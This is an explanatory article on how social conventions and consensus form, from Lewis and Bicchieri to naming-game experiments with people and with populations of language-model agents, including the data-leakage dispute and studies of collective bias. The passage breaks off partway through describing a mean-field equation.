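# Language models in the making of consensus and social conventions

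## Conventions, norms and consensus, and how groups arrive at them

A social convention is a shared way of acting that people follow because others do, even though another way would have worked as well. Examples include driving on the left, the words of a language and most forms of greeting. People rarely agree on conventions explicitly. Philosophers, economists and physicists have long tried to explain how a population comes to share a practice that nobody is in charge of choosing, and experimenters have since observed this happening among paid volunteers.

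Language models now take part in this process. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding each result to the text so far. Researchers call a model an agent when it acts in a series of steps, with its own memory of what has happened to it. Models play three roles in forming agreement. They can reach agreements among themselves, as in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), where groups of agents settled on a shared name. They can mediate between people by drafting a text meant to express what the members of a group can jointly accept. They also supply words and arguments that many people now use in public discussion.

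### Conventions and social norms

The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). He wanted it to require no agreement, spoken or unspoken, because language seems conventional and its first speakers could hardly have used language to agree on it. He started from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and care more about matching than about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the example of two friends who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is equally good, so the payoffs give them no reason to choose one over the other.

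For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how a population behaves when such a problem keeps coming up. Everyone conforms and expects everyone else to. Their preferences among the possible outcomes are roughly alike, and each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had been following it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, British drivers keep left at home because other drivers do, and they keep right in France because drivers there keep right.

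Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions, and critics have attacked nearly every clause of his definition. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Their speech still seems conventional. On Burge's view, the arbitrariness lies in the situation and nobody needs to be aware of it, which makes the concept easier to apply to participants whose beliefs are hard to establish.

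A social norm is a shared rule of conduct that stays in place because of what others expect and how they treat those who break it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) argues that a norm exists only if enough members of a population know the rule and prefer to follow it when they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think one ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people need only these beliefs to conform, while others must also think that breaking the rule may bring a sanction, anything from gossip to ostracism.

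Norms of this kind solve a different problem from conventions. Suppose two people can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate they get 3 each, if both cheat they get 1 each, and if only one cheats, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate, unlike a driver who keeps left because everyone else does. On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes the players' preferences. Someone who expects others to cooperate, and believes they think people should, may then prefer to cooperate too. If both players have this preference, neither wants to switch to cheating when the other cooperates.

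The same behaviour can be a convention in one group and a norm in another. Bicchieri gives the example of dress codes. In an office where people dress down on Fridays, an employee who wears a suit may feel out of place, but nobody will punish the choice. Among teenage members of a Los Angeles gang, clothes signal loyalty, and the group punishes those who deviate. An observer who recorded only what people wore could not tell the two cases apart. The driving convention has also become a norm, since a driver who ignores it endangers other people and they blame him for it. Lewis expected conventions to become norms in this way. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, replied that this tendency is not part of what makes something a convention.

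*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes defining norms by behaviour alone, because beliefs about what others think one ought to do are hard to look for in a machine. It defines a norm as a regularity that could have turned out differently and that members of a community maintain by affecting something the others act as if they care about. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape do not have a norm, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Researchers can test for these properties by removing the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the regularity disappears, or by running the group again from a similar start to see whether it settles on something else.

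### Three things called consensus

A group has a consensus when all or nearly all of its members use, believe or accept the same thing. Use, belief and acceptance are different, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of the others.

People can behave alike without agreeing in belief. Bicchieri considers a community in which women wear a veil although most of them dislike it and do not think that anyone ought to wear one. Each woman sees the others complying, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and concludes that they expect the same of her. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations like this, in which people privately share a view but each believes she is alone in it. A shared belief may also fail to produce shared behaviour. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many individuals condemn corruption and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread.

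Accepting a common text is different from sharing a belief or a habit. Suppose the residents of a town vote for the sentence "The centre should be a better place to walk." Shopkeepers may support it because they hope for new car parks at the edge of town, and cyclists because they hope to see cars banned. The sentence gets near-unanimous support without anyone changing a belief or a habit. It can still give the residents something to work from, but the vote count mostly measures how acceptable the wording is. People who share a belief can also fail to agree on a text, for instance because they distrust whoever drafted it.

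*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) distinguishes local consensus, among people who deal with one another directly, from global consensus, across most of a population. An authority can impose global consensus, and leaders or broadcasters can promote it. Baronchelli calls consensus spontaneous when self-interested individuals produce it without a central institution and without aiming for it.

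### The naming game

In a naming game, randomly paired players earn a reward for choosing the same name for something, with no extra reward if the whole group agrees. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006) studied a minimal version with simulated players, where each game succeeds or fails and no money is involved. Each player has a list of words for a single object, which starts empty. Each game goes as follows.

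1. Chance picks two players, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker says a word from his or her list, choosing at random if there are several. A speaker whose list is empty invents a new word.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to his or her list.
4. If the hearer has the word, the game is a success, and both players delete every other word from their lists.

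Here is one possible course of the game with four players. The last four columns give each player's list after the game.

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Result | Ann | Bob | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Bob | zib (new) | failure | zib | zib | – | – |
| 2 | Cleo to Dan | mok (new) | failure | zib | zib | mok | mok |
| 3 | Bob to Cleo | zib | failure | zib | zib | mok, zib | mok |
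| 4 | Dan to Ann | mok | failure | zib, mok | zib | mok, zib | mok |
| 5 | Ann to Cleo | zib | success | zib | zib | zib | mok |
| 6 | Cleo to Dan | zib | failure | zib | zib | zib | mok, zib |
| 7 | Bob to Dan | zib | success | zib | zib | zib | zib |

After the fourth game, the two words are tied. Ann then happens to say "zib" to Cleo. If she had said "mok", three of the four players would have held only "mok", and the group would probably have settled on it. Lewis's definition of convention includes this arbitrariness.

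The group moves towards one word because common words succeed more often, and after each success the players drop the alternatives. Suppose only two words are left, A and B, and a player who knows only A meets one who knows both. If the first player speaks, the word is A and the second drops B. If the second player speaks, the word is A half the time, with the same result, and B the other half, in which case the first player learns B. In three out of four such meetings, then, the group gains a player who knows only A. The same odds hold for B, so players who know both words more often end up with the one that has more exclusive users. Baronchelli notes that in a large population the larger faction always prevails. Rewards have a similar effect on people. Someone paid for each match does best to guess what the next stranger will say, and the best guide is what recent partners said.

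Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues also proved that the minimal game always ends in agreement. From any position, one player could by chance speak twice in a row to each of the others, using the same word throughout. After the first game the hearer knows the word, and after the second the hearer's list contains nothing else. With *N* players this takes 2(*N* − 1) games, or six for a group of four. Such a sequence is unlikely, but it has some probability *p* above zero. The chance that the group is still divided after *k* stretches of that length is therefore at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

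The proof does not show how long agreement takes, so the researchers ran simulations. With 1,000 players, about 500 different words are in use at the peak. Success then stays rare for a long time before one word takes over quite suddenly, and the takeover is sharper in larger groups. The number of games needed grows roughly as *N*<sup>3/2</sup> for *N* players, so a group a hundred times larger needs about a thousand times as many games, or ten times as many per player.

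Agreement within pairs does not automatically produce agreement in the group, as Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Early pairs settle on different words, and if players always kept the first word that worked, the group would stay divided. But in the minimal game, a player who has just succeeded with one word can still pick up another in the next meeting.

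### What happens with people

Earlier experiments on group agreement had given participants help, such as a leader, a reward for agreement across the group, or information about which option was popular. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The spontaneous emergence of conventions*, provided none of these to their groups of up to 96 people. In each round, two players saw the same picture of a face and simultaneously typed a name for it. They gained money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, then moved on to another partner.

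When the researchers paired people at random from the whole group, everyone settled on one name within about two dozen rounds, according to Pacific Standard's *Whence ‘Spam’?*. When each person played only with a few fixed neighbours, different names took hold in different parts of the network, like regional dialects. Both results match the naming game. The people and rewards were of the same kind in both versions, so the results also show how much the pattern of contact matters.

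Once a convention exists, nobody gains by abandoning it alone. But a committed minority, whose members always use one option whatever the others do, can overturn it. The smallest share of the group that can do this is called the critical mass. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for it in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. The game was again to name a face, with ten cents at stake in each round. As soon as a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all began to enter a different one, such as "Mary", and kept entering it until the end. The other players could not tell who the confederates were.

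The ten groups formed five pairs, and one group in each pair had a larger minority than the other. Minorities of up to 21% failed every time, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. Minorities of 25% to 31% won over most of the ordinary players every time. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

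The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. But the researchers had predicted a threshold of about 25% beforehand, which makes the result more convincing. In their model, each person uses the name they have met most often in their last twelve or so interactions. Ignoring ties, a person switches after meeting the new name in at least seven of the last twelve. If a fifth of the group uses the new name, this happens by chance about 0.4% of the time. The figure rises to 1.4% at a quarter and 6.6% at a third. Each person who switches also makes the new name slightly more common, so others become more likely to switch. Above the threshold, this effect is strong enough to keep the new name spreading, while below it people return to the old name faster than others switch.

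Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not a constant. Theoretical estimates run from about 10% to 40%, largely because of different assumptions about how people decide. In the minimal naming game, two meetings can be enough to convert a player, so a committed minority of about 10% suffices. In the simulations for Centola and colleagues' experiment, described in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the threshold is a little above 10% if people remember only their last four interactions and about 40% if they remember a hundred.

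Observations outside the laboratory vary even more. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite proposals of 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and cases in which as few as 0.3% of a population set off a change in language or behaviour. Researchers in the field cannot vary the size of the minority while holding everything else fixed, so it is hard to know what the committed members contributed. People outside the laboratory also tend to care which convention wins, whereas participants in the experiment had at most a few cents at stake in "Mary". In the 2018 simulations, a minority could overturn a convention even when everyone else liked it twice as much as the alternative. When everyone else liked the alternative twice as much, less than 10% of the group was enough.

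## The naming game played by language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues gave language models much the same face-naming task as the paid volunteers. They wanted to know whether a group of agents would settle on one name without anyone coordinating them, and whether equally good names would be equally likely to win.

### The set-up

Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In every encounter, a program drew two agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's memory started empty and held the two letters chosen and the resulting points from its last five encounters, including which letter was its own.

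The researchers wrote this memory into the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers. They described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", gave the payoffs and the remembered rounds, and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. The model was in effect predicting a player's next move, and the researchers used its answer as the agent's choice. The prompt did not mention a population or a change of partners, so five rounds with five different partners looked like five rounds against one opponent.

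The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every encounter, so that no letter had the advantage of always being listed first. The prompt told the model to think step by step but to give its letter before its reason. The researchers also cut answers off after six tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model could not reason in writing before it chose. They tested whether the models understood the game by asking them about the rules and the record of play. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, although the oldest model was poor at counting its own past choices.

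The four models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since replaced them all.

### Groups that settle on one letter

Most encounters failed at first, as expected when agents with empty memories choose among ten letters. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly became dominant. With three of the four models, the groups shared a convention by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. The number of encounters in a round grows with the size of the group. The classical naming game, simulated with the same number of players and names, produced similar curves. According to Anagnou and Salge, whether such a convention is also a norm depends partly on whether the agents have a stake in it. Here the prompt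 gave them a stake in the form of points.

Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds as smaller groups. Groups that could choose from all 26 letters agreed too, but this is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. Llama 3 agents with empty memories already overwhelmingly chose A from the full alphabet, so their groups hardly needed to coordinate to settle on A.

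The main experiment left A out of its ten letters. With that list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable individual bias, so their groups had no obvious letter to settle on. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 preferred some of the letters from the start, which may have helped their groups agree.

### How neutral agents come to favour a letter

If agents have no preference among equally good letters, each should win about equally often. In the experiment, some letters won much more often than others, even with the two models that had shown no individual bias. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and ran 40 groups with each model.

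| Model | Agents with empty memories choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The percentages are all close enough to 50% for chance to explain the differences. The result for Llama 3 is the most striking because its agents initially leaned very slightly towards Q, but M still won every time, which a small initial preference missed by the test could not explain.

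The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias in Llama 3 groups also depended on the pair of names. The groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Collective bias is therefore very strong for some models and pairs of names, and hard to tell from chance for others.

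For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to the first three encounters. In the first, agents chose M 50.8% of the time. In the second, with one encounter to go on, an agent nearly always kept its letter if the two letters had matched (99.4% of the time) and switched to its partner's if they had not (97.3%). Averaged over the four possible memories, the probability of choosing M was 48.7%, which is still within the range of chance.

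If every agent followed this rule exactly, the group would never agree. Suppose an agent that plays Q meets one that plays M. Each adopts the other's letter, so the group has as many Q players as before. When two agents play the same letter, nothing changes. The group can therefore move towards agreement only if some agents depart from the rule.

By the third encounter, these departures favoured M. The table below pairs each memory with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. In each encounter, the agent's own letter comes first, then its partner's.

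| Memory | Chance of choosing M next | Mirror-image memory | Chance of choosing Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 84.8% | Q–M, then M–Q | 45.1% |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 93.6% | M–M, then M–Q | 84.1% |
| Q–M, then M–M | 100.0% | M–Q, then Q–Q | 99.6% |
| M–M, then M–M | 99.9% | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage on both sides of each row. The largest difference is in the top row, where both agents have failed twice. The agent whose last partner played M switches to M 84.8% of the time, while the agent whose last partner played Q switches to Q only 45.1% of the time and otherwise stays with M. Averaged over all eight memories, the chance of choosing M rises to 56.3%.

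Suppose the two agents in the top row have just met and only one of them played M, so the meeting failed. In their next encounters, the expected number of them playing M is 0.848 + 0.549, or about 1.4. On average, then, the failed meeting increased support for M. Other agents then meet M more often and have more success with it, so they come to play it too.

In the second encounter, the agents leaned slightly towards Q instead of M. An agent that had played Q and seen M switched to M 95.1% of the time, while one that had played M and seen Q switched to Q 99.5% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues note that predicting the winner from this stage would have given the wrong letter.

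Nobody knows why the model treats the two letters differently. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, and the researchers checked whether this extra training was responsible. They gave a version of Llama 3.1 without it two random strings, neither of which the model initially preferred. By the second encounter it chose one of them 63% of the time. But this version hardly played the game, since after both players had chosen the less popular string, it chose that string again only 46.6% of the time. A model can therefore respond lopsidedly without the extra training, but the test is weak evidence of how such a response would affect a group trying to coordinate. In other checks with Llama 3, groups still favoured one option when the researchers used random strings or rewrote the prompt in two other styles.

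*Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, a press release from the researchers' university, City St George's, quotes the lead author as saying that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone". This is only partly right. The percentages in the table describe single agents, and a tester could measure them without running a group by giving one agent those memories. The usual test of individual bias misses them because it gives the agent no memory. The encounters within a group determine how often each memory occurs, so predicting the winner requires both the single-agent percentages and the group's mix of memories.

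### The dispute over data leakage

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents' agreement was probably not spontaneous. Data leakage occurs when researchers test a model on material that was already in its training data. Economists and sociologists have written a great deal about coordination games, and much of this work is probably in the training data of language models. An agent might therefore be reproducing the behavior of players described there. Barrie and Törnberg call spontaneous agreement and data leakage observationally equivalent because both predict that agents will match their partners and groups will converge.

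In the classical naming game, two players who succeed with a word delete all their other words, which makes that word more likely to succeed again. Barrie and Törnberg also found this rule in the experiment's code and concluded that it was trivial for agents to keep choosing the successful letter.

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the deletion rule is an integral part of the naming game, and that agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across the group.

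But the agents do not seem to have followed this rule. Their prompt offered every letter at every encounter, and their memories kept failures as well as successes. After one match on M, a Llama 3.1 agent still chose Q 1% of the time, which it could not have done if Q had been deleted. According to the notes in *AI-norms*, a copy of the experiment's code on GitHub, the code file that Barrie and Törnberg cite is one of two sources of data for the classical model. The objection therefore appears to apply to the simulation that the researchers used for comparison.

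Even when agents follow the rule, agreement can be slow. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) built the rule into a game with no payoffs. The model's only task was to play the hearer. It saw the hearer's list and a proposed word, and answered yes or no on whether to add the word. After a yes, both players deleted every other word from their lists. After a no, the hearer kept its list and added the word if it was new.

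The outcome then depends on the chance *π* that the hearer accepts a word it already has and the chance *φ* that it accepts a word it lacks. In the classical game, *π* is 1 and *φ* is 0. De Nobili and colleagues calculated that a group divided between two words moves towards agreement if 3*π* − 2*φ* − 1 is greater than zero. If hearers never accept unknown words, they must therefore accept known ones more than a third of the time for the group to move towards agreement.

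They tested three small models in groups of 150. With Microsoft's Phi-3, set to answer with almost no randomness, *π* was about 0.75 and *φ* was close to zero. The formula predicts agreement here, but after 175,000 encounters the group had not agreed, and its agents held more than 30 words each. The same model agreed much sooner when its answers were more random. The deletion rule pushes a group towards agreement, but how long that takes depends heavily on the model's answers.

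The leakage objection is harder to dismiss. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked each one, ten times, whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable about convergence, though many got that right too.

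Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was a single player. Most research on the naming game concerns populations, so they infer that the models were not drawing on that research. This inference is rather weak, because the prompt mentions only two players and a model could have learned to match its partner from any textbook on coordination games.

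Their next argument, that the models' advice about the game is a poor guide to how they played it, is better. When asked, the models recommended sticking with the first choice that succeeded, which would have left the group divided. But agents that had succeeded with a letter usually dropped it after a single failure. In the table above, an agent that matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 93.6% of the time.

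Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a model that recognises a game may not use what it has learned about it, since the instructions in the prompt could override that knowledge. They concede that this is difficult to test. As further evidence, they cite experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or cheat. The models did not play like typical people, or like players who knew the game and cooperated throughout.

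Leakage is least able to explain which letter wins. A model's training data may have included the finding that groups converge, but no published experiment has shown that M wins over Q, and the strength of the preference differs between models. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone using Q even switched to M without outside influence, whereas a model that had learned to keep a working convention should have stayed with Q. Committed minorities could also overturn established conventions, which shows that the agents responded to what their partners did.

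Leakage plausibly explains why a single agent tries to match its partner at all, and the 2025 experiment cannot rule this out. It does not explain how the agents then came to share a particular letter. That depended on the order of encounters and on each model's uneven responses, which must also come from training in some way but are not memories of a known result.

The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" and "spontaneous" mean. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local encounters without a central authority, and agents can meet that definition whatever text they were trained on. Barrie and Törnberg do not count behaviour as spontaneous if agents have copied it from descriptions of people. They acknowledge that a similar problem arises with people, and cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome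 that theory predicts in coordination games.

The force of this objection also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Researchers who want to know how groups of agents will behave can observe them without knowing where their habits came from, but those who use agents as stand-ins for people need to know that the agents act for similar reasons. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not treat their agents as stand-ins, so the objection weakens their study less than it weakens simulations that do.

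### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

Barrie and Törnberg suggested testing models on a game they could not have seen before. Another option is to keep a familiar game but change the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer rewarded. A model that responds to incentives should then change its behaviour, while one that is repeating what it has read should not. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of twelve models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, across five kinds of game.

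- In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time on average. None of the twelve models was in that range.
- In a public goods game, four players receive 20 points each per round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, so the group gains from a contribution and the contributor loses. People start by giving about half and then give less. Eight of eleven models matched the first round and none matched the last.
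- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People offer about 40 on average, and one model in twelve did the same. In the related dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, no model matched what people give.
- In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People most often ask for 17. The closest match to human choices came from Qwen3-32B, the largest model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family in the test.
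- In the naming game, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters, people always form a convention, and ten of the twelve models did so.

The models do not appear to be simply reproducing the results of published experiments. The decline in people's contributions during public goods games is one of the best-documented findings in the field, yet seven of the eleven models ended up contributing more than they had at the start. When Bin Tareaf let players pay to punish one another, which raises contributions among people, last-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared.

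The altered ultimatum game gave mixed results. A player who refused an offer received 40 points, so it was better to refuse anything lower. Bin Tareaf presented each model with the same range of offers, from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, switched from refusing to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it 40. People in the ordinary game tend to start refusing at about a third of the total, so the model seems to have learned this threshold from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Recall of human behaviour does not explain this failure to respond to the payoffs.

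The altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating had the higher payoff in every round, showed a clearer sign of recall. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but cheated in 32% of final rounds. People often cheat at the end of the ordinary game, when the other player can no longer retaliate, but they would have had no reason to in the altered version.

In the altered naming game, players earned points for choosing different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the tendency to form conventions, and counts the result as evidence that the finding is robust. In the leakage dispute, the same result counts against the finding, because agents that keep matching when they are rewarded for differing are not following their incentives.

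### How fast the models agree

The benchmark's naming game also showed that researchers can easily misread quick agreement. Six models met the test for a convention after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Full records survive for five of them. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first 20 encounters, always on the first name in the list, which they could not have learned from one another while their memories were empty.

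In this version every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still agreed on the same name as before but now needed 75 to 129 encounters. They had been relying partly on the order of the list and partly on a shared preference for one name. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long as before.

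Even with shuffled lists, the models were about 2 to 28 times as fast as the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 encounters in the same benchmark. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents negotiate to some extent, but that a shared preference gives them a large head start.

These ratios depend on how the classical game is set up, and in the 2025 experiment it was about as fast as the language models. That experiment also guarded better against giving the models a head start. It shuffled its lists throughout, most early encounters failed, and agents had no preference between Q and M before they had any memories. The shared-preference explanation fits the experiment's 26-letter test well but its two-letter results poorly.

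Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game. Their answers did not predict their behaviour in any of the games, which undercuts Barrie and Törnberg's method of detecting leakage by asking models. Small changes to the prompt sometimes had large effects. Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described their character in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 always formed a convention when the prompt told the agents to be self-interested, and never did without that instruction. The larger Llama 3.1 in the 2025 experiment had not needed it. Because the small models varied so much, the benchmark is a poor basis for predicting how the strongest models will behave.

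### Newer models without rewards

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported naming games with more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The prompt offered no points and did not ask for agreement. It stated only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing, and it listed three meaningless five-letter labels and the last 20 labels the agent had heard. Groups still converged. When all 24 agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and started with empty memories, the winning label varied between runs.

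Barrie and Törnberg had suggested that agents might connect the description of the payoffs with what they know about coordination games. This version had no payoffs, although a model might still have recognised a naming game from the mention of players and labels. Minegishi and colleagues offer a more basic explanation, that models tend to exaggerate whatever is most common in their prompt. If 12 of the 20 labels in an agent's memory are the same, for instance, the agent will say that label more than 60% of the time. Its listeners then hear the label more often and exaggerate it too. A group can agree this way even if no agent is trying to coordinate or has read about the game.

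The strength of this tendency differs between models, and this affects whose label wins in a mixed group. Minegishi and colleagues grouped eight agents from each of three related models and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label. In all seven model families tested, the most capable model's label won most often, although no label was better than another. When they mixed a larger and a smaller Claude model in equal numbers, the larger model's label won 81% of the time. With three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time.

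## Group size, networks and committed minorities in model populations

Most of the groups that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested had 24 agents, and any agent could meet any other. Groups in practical use may be much larger, and each agent may deal with only a few others. Testing such groups with live models is expensive. If each round has as many encounters as agents, 20 rounds with 10,000 agents take 400,000 answers from the model, and researchers need hundreds of runs to tell a tendency from chance.

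### From live models to stored probabilities

Three of the same researchers and a fourth colleague avoided this problem in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) by working out in advance how a model responds to every memory an agent could have. They allowed only two words and a memory of up to five encounters. Each remembered encounter can take four forms, because the agent and its partner each said one of two words. There is one empty memory, 4 memories with one encounter, 16 with two, and so on up to 1,024 with five, which makes 1,365 in all.

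For each memory, the researchers gave the model the usual prompt and read off the scores from which it picks its next word. If the two words have scores *a* and *b*, the probability of the first word is

*P* = *e*<sup>*a*/*T*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*a*/*T*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*/*T*</sup>)

where *T*, the temperature, controls how random the answers are. The researchers set *T* to 0.5. If the first word's score is one point higher than the second's, the model then says the first word about 88% of the time.

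Once these probabilities are in a table, the simulation no longer needs the model. A program picks two agents, looks up the probability for each agent's memory and draws a word for each. It then adds the encounter to both memories, dropping the oldest encounter from a memory that is full.

This works because a model's answer depends only on its prompt, so two agents with the same memory have the same probabilities. Flint and colleagues checked the table against live answers in the 2025 preprint of their paper. For one model and one pair of words, they collected 1,000 live answers to each of 64 memories. The answers differed significantly from the table for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. They also ran live groups for three of the study's 44 combinations of model and word pair, and these groups ended up with much the same preferences as the simulated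 ones. The results for most combinations therefore rest on the table alone.

The four models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. They were released in 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the current generation.

### Biases that interaction amplifies, creates or reverses

The study used eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young", from a benchmark of social stereotypes. The agents only had to match each other, and the prompt gave the words no context, so a group that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" has not expressed an opinion about anyone.

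Flint and colleagues ran 24 agents 1,000 times for each combination and found three kinds of result. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o each produced all three, with the same word pairs.

| Word pair | Agents with empty memories | Groups | Effect of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | lean towards "Mexican" | settle on "Mexican" more often still | amplifies the bias |
| White, African | have no preference | favour "African" | creates a bias |
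| straight, gay | lean towards "straight" | favour "gay" | reverses the bias |

If players in the classical naming game have a fixed preference for one word, the group amplifies that preference but never creates or reverses a bias. A group can create or reverse a bias only if its agents' preferences change with what they remember, as happened with the Llama 3.1 agents that came to favour M over Q by their third encounter.

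The direction also depends on the model. Agents with empty memories treated "her" and "his" almost identically in all four models, but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups came to favour "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups came to favour "his". Flint and colleagues call such results collective misalignment, meaning that a group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences. The choice need not conflict with any human value.

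### Why large groups always choose the same word

Larger groups settled more reliably on one particular word of the two, called the strong word. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", it was "African".

| Number of agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the strong word. Two Llama 3.1 agents were enough for "short" and "tall", but QwQ-32B groups choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. Size can also change the kind of result. Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

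In a small group, the word that happens to be used most in the first few encounters soon fills most agents' memories, and the other agents adopt it. Chance matters less in a large group because random differences mostly cancel out. If each agent starts with one of two words at random, the share using either word will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000. In the larger group, the models' uneven responses to their memories therefore have time to determine which word prevails.

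A test on a small group can therefore mislead. Ten GPT-4o agents would lean moderately towards "African", but a thousand would never choose anything else. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered their partners' reasons. Bias still grew with group size, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

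### The equation for very large groups

If luck cancels out completely, an equation can replace the simulation. Flint and colleagues used a mean-field equation, which treats every agent as meeting the average of the whole population:

d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* = −*x*<sub>*k*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*, *j*)

There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 possible memories.

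- *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of agents that currently have memory *k*, and d*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/d*t* is the speed at which that share is changing. One unit of time is long enough for each agent to have one encounter on average.
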